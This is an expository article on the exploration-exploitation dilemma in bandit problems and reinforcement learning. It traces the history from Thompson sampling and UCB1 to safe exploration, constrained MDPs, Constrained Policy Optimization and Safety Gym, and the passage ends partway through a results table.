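# The exploration-exploitation dilemma and the safe exploration problem

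## Exploration and exploitation in bandit problems, 1933 to 2002

The exploration-exploitation dilemma is a problem in statistics and machine learning about how to act while still learning. A system that learns from the results of its own actions can exploit, taking the action that looks best on present evidence, or explore, taking another action for what it may learn from the result. Exploration usually sacrifices some immediate reward for better choices later. The safe exploration problem is a more severe version in which a single trial can do irreparable damage. Mathematicians studied the milder version first, and safety researchers later adopted most of their terms.

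Many of those terms belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and it learns by changing the policy to increase total reward. For a robot that collects litter in an office, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions might include searching another room and driving back to the charger, and each piece of litter might earn one point. The standard model of such an environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, single runs after which the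 agent returns to a starting state, as a chess program does after each game.

An agent that learns from rewards gets less information than a supervised learning system, which is given the correct answer to every training question. If an action brings a reward of 3, the agent has to try another action to find out whether that one would bring 5.

### Bandit problems and regret

The dilemma arises even in an environment with only one state. In the *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among K options, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average, and no choice affects later situations. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that the name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms. An ordinary slot machine is called a one-armed bandit because it takes players' money in the long run. Lai and Robbins thought clinical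 trials were a worthier application, where the treatments are the arms and each patient is a pull. Advertisers have since used a variant, in which the agent sees some information before each choice, to decide which ad to show. McGill University's *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a student lecture, also lists language models as a use.

The usual measure of a policy is its *regret*, the total reward it loses on average by comparison with always pulling the best arm. Over n rounds,

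$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\mu_j\,E[T_j(n)] = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\Delta_j\,E[T_j(n)]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average reward of arm j, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages, $E[T_j(n)]$ is the expected number of times the policy pulls arm j, and $\Delta_j = \mu^* - \mu_j$ is the gap between arm j and the best arm. The second form is the handier one. Every pull of an inferior arm costs its gap, so the whole matter comes down to counting inferior pulls. A policy that keeps giving a fixed share of its rounds to an inferior arm has regret that grows in proportion to n.

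Suppose a bandit has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise give nothing, so the gap between their average rewards is 0.1. Over a million rounds, someone who knew which arm was better would collect 600,000 on average, and someone who alternated between the arms would collect 50,000 less.

### Greedy choice and Thompson's alternative

The obvious policy is the greedy one, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the worse arm pays on its first pull and the better arm does not. The better arm's average is then zero, and the worse arm's average always stays above zero because it includes one success. The greedy policy therefore never pulls the better arm again. It loses an average of 0.1 per round for the rest of the million rounds, or about 100,000 in total. Because this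 happens with probability 0.2, the expected loss from getting stuck this way is about 20,000.

The true figure is higher because the agent can also get stuck in other ways. If both first pulls pay nothing and the agent breaks ties at random, it sticks with whichever arm pays first, which is the worse arm 5 times in 11. This adds roughly another 9,000. Since the agent never switches arms after that, doubling the number of rounds doubles the loss.

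In a 1933 paper on dividing patients between two treatments, William R. Thompson proposed giving each treatment a share of the patients equal to the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is the better one. In the modern form of this method, *Thompson sampling*, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the true average reward of each arm. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent starts with a uniform prior over an arm's true average reward $\theta$, the density after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is proportional to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$.

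Greedy choice gets trapped when the worse arm has one success and the better arm has one failure. Thompson sampling can escape because it still picks the better arm next with probability 1/6. As results come in, the distributions narrow and the method automatically pulls the worse arm less often. Thompson had no theory of how fast the losses accumulate, and proofs that his method's regret grows only logarithmically came only in 2012.

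### Forced trials, from Robbins to epsilon-greedy

Robbins (1952) stated the problem in general mathematical form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a prize of one dollar for every head. His first rule was to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run this loses at most 17.2 cents a toss, while picking one coin at random and sticking to it can lose up to 50 cents. The rule is still poor because it uses only the result of the last toss. With the 0.5 and 0.6 arms, it chooses the better arm in five rounds out of nine and loses about 4.4 cents a toss, only slightly less than the 5 cents lost by simply alternating between them.

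In Robbins's second, more important rule, the player starts by writing down two endless lists of round numbers, one for each coin. The lists are so sparse that their combined share of all rounds shrinks to zero. On a listed round, the player tosses the assigned coin regardless of earlier results. On every other round, the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. Both averages converge to their true values because the lists never end. The forced tosses are also rare enough to add nothing to the average loss per toss in the limit, so that loss goes to zero for any two coins. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024), this rule became the prototype for a class of control rules that engineers call "certainty equivalence control with forcing".

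But a guarantee that the average loss goes to zero is weak. It holds when total regret grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and also when it grows as $n/\ln n$, which is about 72,000 over a million rounds. Robbins left open how sparse the lists should be, and he and Lai later pointed out that the best choice depends on the averages the player does not know.

*Epsilon-greedy*, the version most common in reinforcement learning, replaces the lists with random choice. With probability ε the agent pulls an arm at random, and otherwise it pulls the current leader. At ε = 0.1, the worse of two arms gets at least 5% of the rounds, however clear the evidence against it. Over a million rounds, that is at least 50,000 pulls and a loss of at least 5,000. The policy cannot get stuck as greedy choice does, but its regret also grows in proportion to time because it never reduces its rate of exploration.

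The natural fix is to shrink ε as evidence accumulates. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows logarithmically if ε falls as $cK/(d^2n)$, where n is the current round, c is a large enough constant and d is no larger than the smallest gap between the best arm and any inferior one. With c = 6 and d = 0.1, the two-arm agent plays at random for the first 1,200 rounds, and all its random pulls over the million rounds add about 460 to its regret. Setting d requires knowing in advance roughly how close the arms are.

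### The Gittins index

One form of the problem has an exactly optimal policy, which is not claimed for any of the rules above. The British statistician John Gittins set it out in full in 1979, after first results in 1974. In this form, the agent has prior beliefs about each arm and discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t rounds away by $\beta^t$, with β below 1. Calculating the best policy directly is infeasible, since two arms and two possible rewards over 1,000 rounds give $2^{2000}$ possible histories. Gittins showed that the agent can instead compute one number for each arm from that arm's record alone, and that always pulling the arm with the highest number is optimal.

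That number is the *Gittins index*, which Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, writes as

$$G_i = \sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t r_i(t)\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\right]}$$

The numerator is the discounted reward that the agent expects from pulling arm i until it stops at time τ, and the denominator is the discounted time this takes. The index is therefore the highest rate of reward the agent can expect from the arm if it is free to stop when results are poor. It also equals the fixed reward per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward and pulling the arm.

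Uncertainty about an option is valuable because one can stop choosing it. In Weber's example, one drug has 2 successes and 3 failures, and the other has 6 successes and 7 failures. Starting from uniform beliefs, the estimated success rates are 0.43 and 0.47, so a greedy doctor would choose the second drug. At β = 0.9, however, the first drug has a slightly higher index. Doctors know less about it, so its true success rate could be further above the estimate, and they can stop using it if it performs poorly.

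Weber repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who, asked how he would respond to news that the bandit problem had been solved, said it was not the kind of problem that could have a solution. The solution is fairly narrow because it requires prior beliefs and discounting, and it does not carry over to MDPs in general. Discounting also gives distant rewards almost no value, so an optimal agent may settle permanently on the worse arm because the expected gain from exploring further no longer outweighs the immediate reward it would give up.

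### Why regret must grow with the logarithm of time

Lai and Robbins dropped both the prior beliefs and the discounting, and asked how slowly regret can grow. They proved that

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{R_n}{\ln n}\;\ge\;\sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*}\frac{\Delta_j}{I(j,*)}$$

Here $I(j,*)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly draws from arm j show that it is worse than the best arm. If arm j and the best arm pay 0 or 1 with success rates p and q respectively, the divergence is $p\ln(p/q)+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

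The logarithm comes from comparing two cases, one in which an arm's true rate is 0.5 and one in which it is just above 0.6, making it the best arm. Suppose an agent has pulled the arm m times in the first case. The second case could have produced the same results by bad luck, but the odds against that explanation grow roughly as $e^{mI}$. If the agent gives up on the arm while those odds are well short of n to one, it would also give up in the second case with probability well above 1/n. It would then play an inferior arm for nearly all of the n rounds, and its regret would grow as a power of n. To prevent this, the agent must keep pulling the arm until $e^{mI}$ reaches about n, which takes about $\ln n / I$ pulls even when the arm is inferior.

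The theorem covers only policies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the true averages are. Without that condition it would be false, because always pulling the second arm produces no regret when that arm is the better one.

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, I is 0.0204. Over a million rounds, where ln n is 13.8, the formula gives about 677 pulls of the worse arm and a regret of about 68. The formula describes how fast regret must eventually grow, so a good policy could lose less than 68 in its first million rounds without contradicting the theorem.

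### Optimism and UCB1

Lai and Robbins also built policies that reach this rate. The agent keeps testing an apparently inferior arm as long as its upper confidence bound, a figure that the arm's true average is unlikely to exceed, is at least as high as the leading arm's estimated average. This is the principle of *optimism*, which treats an uncertain action as if it were as good as the evidence allows. But their bounds were generally hard to compute, and the results held only as the number of trials approached infinity.

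Auer and colleagues removed both drawbacks with a policy called UCB1, a variant of a simpler rule that Agrawal had published in 1995. It requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average so far, t is the number of rounds and $s_j$ is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The second term is the bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with each pull of the arm and creeps up while the agent neglects it. In the situation that traps greedy choice, UCB1 returns to the better arm by the seventh round at the latest, even if the worse arm pays every single time until then.

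The proof turns on the size of the bonus. For UCB1 to pull an inferior arm, one of three things must be true: the best arm's average lies below its true value by more than its bonus, the inferior arm's average lies above its true value by more than its bonus, or the inferior arm's bonus still exceeds half the gap. For given numbers of pulls, each of the first two has probability at most $t^{-4}$, so together they add only a constant to the count of bad pulls. The third stops being possible after $8\ln n/\Delta_j^2$ pulls. Multiplying by the gaps gives a guarantee for every n:

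$$R_n \le 8\sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_j} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Delta_j$$

For the two arms this comes to 1,105.2 + 0.4, or about 1,106. Unlike the 68 of Lai and Robbins, this is a guaranteed upper bound at a million rounds. It is about sixteen times larger, partly because the proof is loose. UCB2, a more complicated policy in the same paper, lowers the leading constant from $8/\Delta_j^2$ to nearly $1/(2\Delta_j^2)$, which in this example removes almost all of the difference.

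Auer and colleagues also tested their policies in simulations of 100,000 rounds on seven sets of arms, averaging the results over 100 runs. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε was nearly always the best when they tuned it to the problem, but it deteriorated quickly when they did not. A version of UCB1 that also estimates each arm's variance did about as well in most cases without such tuning, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

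### The ten-armed test

The best-known comparison over short runs is a simulation by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in chapter 2 of their textbook on reinforcement learning. They generated 2,000 bandit problems with ten arms each. They drew each arm's true average reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pull returned a reward equal to that average plus random noise with variance 1. They ran each policy for 1,000 rounds on every problem.

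Greedy choice levelled off at a reward of about 1 per round, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the first samples from the best arm were low and the policy never went back to it, as in the two-arm example. Epsilon-greedy did better with both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.1 it usually found the best arm early, but it never chose that arm more than 91% of the time, because it chose at random in 10% of rounds and picked the best arm in only a tenth of those. With ε = 0.01 it learned more slowly but would have overtaken the other setting in a longer run. An upper-confidence-bound policy generally beat ε = 0.1 after the first ten rounds, which it spent trying each arm once.

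Sutton and Barto also tested a cruder form of optimism. They set every initial estimate to +5, far above any likely reward, and let the agent choose greedily. Each pull brought less than the estimate, so the agent moved on to another arm, and it tried all ten several times before the estimates settled. This did worse than epsilon-greedy at first and better later. The effect wears off, so it doesn't help if the arms change later. They also cautioned that confidence bounds are hard to use when rewards drift or when an environment has very many states.

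### The cost of a bad pull

All these results assume that a bad pull loses only one round's reward, which is at most 1 in the setting of UCB1, and that every arm is still available on the same terms in the next round. Under that assumption, it makes sense to pull every arm at least once without knowing anything about it, and to give the largest bonus to the arm with the fewest pulls. The clinical trial fits the mathematics only because a patient's death on the worse drug counts as one missing success, and both drugs are still available for the next patient.

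## Irreversible mistakes and the 2016 statement of the safe exploration problem

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit problem, an action also affects which rewards the agent can get later. A litter-collecting robot that tries an unfamiliar corridor loses only a few minutes if the corridor is clean, but if it falls down a staircase at the end, it can never collect litter again. The best-known guarantees for learning in MDPs hold only if the agent can recover from any mistake.

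### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) showed in *R-max* how to apply optimism to a whole MDP. Their agent plans with a deliberately false model of its environment. The model contains every real state and one imaginary state, where every action gives the maximum reward, $R_{max}$, forever. At the start, every action in every real state also gives $R_{max}$ and leads to the imaginary state. The agent follows the best plan under this model for a fixed number of steps. It corrects an action's reward after the first try. After a set number of tries, it also replaces the action's imaginary transition with the transition frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

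The agent explores without explicitly choosing to, because it always maximises reward in a model where actions it has not yet tried enough lead to the highest rewards. Suppose familiar actions give a reward of 0.5 per step, $R_{max}$ is 1, the plan covers 100 steps and an untried action is ten steps away. Even if those ten steps give no reward, going there yields 90 in the model, while staying yields 50. Once no unfamiliar action is worth reaching even under the model's optimistic assumptions, the agent's plan is close to optimal in the real environment too. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, the agent reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

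Brafman and Tennenholtz also recognized a limit to this result. If one action in the starting state is right and any other leads to a state of very low value, a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess correctly. They therefore judged a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. This standard guarantees almost nothing in an environment with a *trap*, a group of states that the agent cannot leave and where its reward stays low. If the reward in the trap is zero, every policy scores zero from its worst starting state, and an agent stuck in the trap meets the standard. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought their results were mainly interesting in environments where every state can be reached from every other.

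### The assumption that every state stays reachable

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built this assumption into a single number. The *diameter* D of an MDP is the average time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for whichever pair of states takes longest. Their algorithm, UCRL2, considers all the MDPs that fit its observations so far, picks the one with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for it. With S states and A actions, its regret after n steps is, with probability at least 1 − η,

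$$R_n \le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,n\,\log(n/\eta)}$$

The diameter appears because an exploratory action can take the agent to a bad part of the environment, and the agent may need up to D steps to get back. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on D, since for sufficiently large n every algorithm has regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAn}$ in some MDP with these parameters.

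A hypothetical robot can be in one of two states, on a floor or in a pit. On the floor, it receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays put. Jumping lands it in the pit, where it receives nothing. If each step in the pit gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out, the diameter is 1,000 and the robot loses about 500 in reward per fall on average. At η = 0.05, the UCRL2 bound falls below the worst possible loss, 0.5 per step, only after about 1.1 trillion steps. If the robot can never get out, the diameter is infinite and there is no bound. An optimistic robot still jumps, because it hasn't ruled out that jumping gives a reward of 1, and over a million steps it loses nearly 500,000 in reward.

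Refusing to jump doesn't solve the problem, because in another environment that looks the same from the floor, the jump leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. There, a cautious robot that stays where it is gets 0.5 less per step. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and write that nearly all of learning theory avoids it by assuming that agents can recover from any error.

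An infinite diameter causes problems even without traps. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) studies environments whose list of states includes some that the agent can never reach, such as impossible combinations of position and speed for a simulated car. Optimistic agents assume these states give the maximum reward and keep searching for a way in, so their regret grows in proportion to time. Fruit and colleagues proposed ruling out a route to an unseen state once the agent has tried it often enough without success. But they assumed that the agent can get back to its starting state from anywhere it can reach, which excludes traps.

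### A fallback policy for a gas turbine

Engineers who wanted to use reinforcement learning on industrial plants could not assume that there were no traps. In 2008 Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, published *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They called a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is critical if the agent can still get out safely but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

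Their test case was a simulated gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but also causes a damaging hum. At each step the controller can change the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.05, and the hum is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level. With fuel at 0.95 and a hum of 5, the turbine earns a reward of about 2.7, well above the fatal threshold of −1, but the controller can no longer save it. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the reward falls to about 0.1 on the next step and −6.3 on the one after. An agent that judged safety by its current reward would treat such states as safe.

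Hans and colleagues gave the agent two safeguards. One is a function, learned from experience, that estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed a cautious *fallback policy*. The other is the fallback policy, which takes over in unfamiliar states and steers the agent back to known ones. In two experiments the agent explored much of the safe region without a fatal transition and collected enough data to learn an optimal policy. But the simulation had only two variables and no randomness, and in one experiment the fallback policy was a safe controller supplied in advance.

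### Exploring only where return is possible

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that this kind of method relies on the agent's best estimate of the dynamics and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. They proposed instead that the agent explore only if it will probably be able to return to where it started.

In their set-up, the agent has a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible environments P. It leaves home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time T someone recalls it. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if some return policy satisfies

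$$E_\beta\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\ge\delta$$

where $S_T$ is the state at the time of recall and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. The same return policy has to serve for all the environments that the agent considers possible. Otherwise the criterion would allow a trip from which the way back is certainly either left or up, when the agent has no idea which.

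Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Planning with average probabilities can overestimate the agent's chance of getting home. Suppose the way home includes a climb that is possible for four of the five heights an unseen square might have. A planner that uses averages gives each attempt an independent 80% chance of success, so it predicts that the agent will get up eventually. But the slope is either climbable or it isn't, so trying again does not help. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore subtracted a penalty for uncertainty at each step. In this example, the penalty makes the calculated chance of getting home 0.6, a conservative estimate of the true 0.8.

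The agent first finds the best return policy and a lower bound on that policy's chance of success from each state. It then finds the policy that explores the most while keeping the overall bound above δ. This second step is a constrained MDP, meaning an MDP with a limit on a quantity besides reward. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and repeats both steps. The exploration bonus can come from R-max or most other optimistic methods.

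They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps and was scored by how much it reduced uncertainty about the height map, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
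|---|---:|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. Even at the strict 0.98 level, the safety rule more than doubled what the rover learned, while planning with averages at that level did as badly as having no rule. Requiring a guaranteed return made exploration impossible. The Mars result comes from one stretch of terrain, but safe explorers also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds. In both tests the only danger was getting stuck, and a stuck explorer learns nothing more. It is much less clear that safety helps exploration when a mistake harms a bystander and the agent can carry on.

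*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a follow-up on Martian terrain in which the rover must be able to return and must stay within a safety limit that depends on unknown heights.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei later repeated an objection they credit to Pecka and Svoboda, that a ban on irreversible actions rules out good ones as well as bad. Removing a tumour is irreversible, and a rover might do its most valuable work at the bottom of a crater it can never leave. Ray and colleagues accept the criterion as a rule of thumb for some robots but consider it irrelevant to many other problems. The criterion also depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the rover's position, a rover that breaks an instrument and drives home counts as safe.

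### What an agent cannot learn by trying

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divided the field's methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. They concluded that no agent can completely avoid bad states in a high-risk environment without some outside knowledge. An agent that learns only from its own experience has to enter a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad, and by then it may be in a trap. The outside knowledge might be demonstrations, advice from a teacher or, as with the turbine, an existing controller.

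### Safe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The safe exploration problem entered the AI safety agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to discuss accidents in machine learning without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. They listed five problems, grouped by where the design went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

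Some accidents come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, and more learning won't help because the objective gives the vase no value. Others happen because the right objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. Safe exploration concerns a third kind, in which the objective is correct but the agent knows too little. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to find out what happens. Its reward function may penalise the short circuit heavily, and a fully informed robot would never cause one, but a robot that learns this by trial and error receives the penalty only after the first short circuit.

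Amodei and colleagues argue that exploration is dangerous because it means taking actions whose consequences the agent can't predict well. In an Atari game the worst result is a lost game, but a robot helicopter can crash. Neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max is designed to avoid dangerous results.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that methods which explore coherently, following one unfamiliar policy for a long time, could do more harm than random actions. The paper offers no experiment to test this, but arithmetic supports it when the danger lies several steps away. If a disaster takes ten wrong actions in a row, an epsilon-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 that otherwise acts correctly has about a one in ten trillion chance of making them on any given attempt. An R-max agent plans the whole sequence if the untried action at the end looks attractive enough. When a single wrong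 action is fatal, random exploration is dangerous too.

Yet people often recognise danger without experiencing it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Choosing between the two takes very little prior knowledge. The example fits García and Fernández's conclusion, because the buyer already knows something about both tigers and books.

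Engineers often hand-code knowledge of what an agent should avoid. They might program a helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in far too many ways to list.

### Six routes and their weaknesses

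Amodei and colleagues described six more general approaches. One is to replace expected reward with a *risk-sensitive criterion*, such as the worst-case result, the chance of a very bad result or the variance. They noted that these methods were still untested with deep neural networks. García and Fernández had already found problems with such criteria. In a simulated cliff world, an agent that maximised its worst-case result was too pessimistic to reach its goal. Penalising variance also punishes unexpectedly good results, and an agent that learns the probability of a crash from experience has to crash repeatedly to estimate it.

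*Demonstrations* can replace much of the exploration, because an agent that copies an expert starts from a nearly optimal policy and may need to explore only close to it. However, García and Fernández point out that initial examples cannot prevent accidents when the agent later departs from them to improve. In *simulation*, crashes do no real damage, but no simulator captures every complex situation, so Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

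*Bounded exploration* lets the agent take any action within a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm, such as the open air far above the ground for a quadcopter. Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion is a version of this. The method requires knowing where the region ends, or having a model good enough to predict it. *Trusted policy oversight* lets the agent dive towards the ground as long as a trusted policy could still pull it out in time. This requires both a reliable policy and a model of the environment, and a poor fallback policy makes the agent too cautious. When Hans and colleagues learned a fallback policy from a short record of 324 transitions, the agent rejected safe actions and explored a smaller area than it did with the ready-made controller.

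The last route, *human oversight*, is for the agent to check risky actions with a person. The agent may explore too much or too quickly for a person to check every action, so it has to judge which ones are risky enough to ask about. Much of the original problem is that it lacks this judgement. It also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

Amodei and colleagues proposed testing agents in a suite of toy environments with many kinds of pitfall, both physical and abstract. The dangers should follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict them without experiencing them first. Helicopter competitions and the Mars simulations already served part of this purpose, but an agent can learn the dangers peculiar to one environment and still be unable to avoid those of another. The eventual goal was a single system that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every environment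 in the suite. Progress towards such a suite was slow at first. Ray and colleagues noted that a set of small test environments for AI safety published in 2017 included only one for safe exploration.

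## Learning under safety constraints, 2017 to 2026

In much of the work that followed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for doing something dangerous, with a limit on the cost. Eitan Altman set out the underlying model in his 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

### A budget for expected cost

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with a cost signal and a *cost budget* d, both chosen by the designer. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

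$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy earns on average in an episode and $J_C(\pi)$ is the total cost that it runs up on average. Many versions also discount later rewards and costs by a factor γ per step.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each parcel it delivers and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision, with a limit of two collisions per shift on average. A robot that has 200 collisions in one shift out of every hundred and none in the others complies. If a collision can kill someone, even a limit of 0.01 collisions per shift allows one death per hundred shifts. Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, or a separate limit for each state.

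It also matters when the limit applies. If only the final policy has to comply, the robot may collide any number of times while it learns. If every policy used in training has to comply, the robot may still average two collisions a shift throughout training. The strictest version requires every step to be safe. Safe exploration requires at least that the agent comply throughout training, but most of the popular algorithms guarantee compliance only at the end.

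### Penalties that adjust themselves

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward can discourage collisions, but the right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot ignored the boundary and incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

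OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, compares the alternative to a fine. The designer of a self-driving taxi picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine for collisions until the taxi meets it. This is the *Lagrangian method*. The agent maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$, where λ is the current penalty, and after each round of training the algorithm sets

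$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

with a learning rate α. Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.01, the penalty is 0.2 and the current policy costs 65 per episode. The new penalty is 0.2 + 0.01 × (65 − 25) = 0.6. A shortcut that brings 10 points of reward and 20 of cost was worth 10 − 4 = 6 under the old penalty. Under the new one it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent learns to avoid it.

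The correction came only after the policy had gone 40 over budget. If the penalty had been zero and the cost 20, the penalty would have stayed at zero however fast the cost was climbing. The penalty also comes down slowly, falling by only 0.1 if the cost now drops to 15.

Starting with a very high penalty does not solve this. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple environments, the agent stayed within the limit but earned much less reward. A high penalty also falls while the agent is still too clumsy to do any harm. Under a Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot roughly kept within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. The quantity being limited then rose sharply, faster than the penalty could.

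Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillation in Lagrangian methods to the update rule. This rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates around its target. They added one term that responds to the present violation and another to how fast the cost is changing. On a simulated four-legged robot with a budget of 200, these terms damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a serious problem with Lagrangian methods and mentions newer controllers meant to reduce it.

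### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy used in training within the cost limit. CPO runs the current policy and uses the results to estimate how reward and cost would change under slightly different policies. It considers only policies within a small distance δ of the current one, measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action distributions. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. CPO recalculates the penalty for cost at each update, so it doesn't use an outdated one. If estimation errors have taken the agent so far over the limit that no nearby policy complies, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

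The estimates get worse as the new policy moves away from the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved that the damage is limited:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action in place of the old. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so with an $\epsilon_C$ of only 0.1 the theorem allows more cost than the agent could incur. The theorem justifies the algorithm's design but does not assure safety in practice.

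In the original experiments, CPO still stayed close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often exceeded it or overcorrected. In most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues also gave the agent a margin of safety by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

### Safety Gym

Two years later Ray, Achiam and a colleague at OpenAI got the opposite result using Safety Gym, a set of 18 environments with constraints that combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered space whose layout changes every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step adds a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or hitting a moving object. The team set the cost limit at 25 per episode.

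They compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. They ran each algorithm three times per environment, and all scores are relative to ordinary PPO's. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the budget, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
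|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
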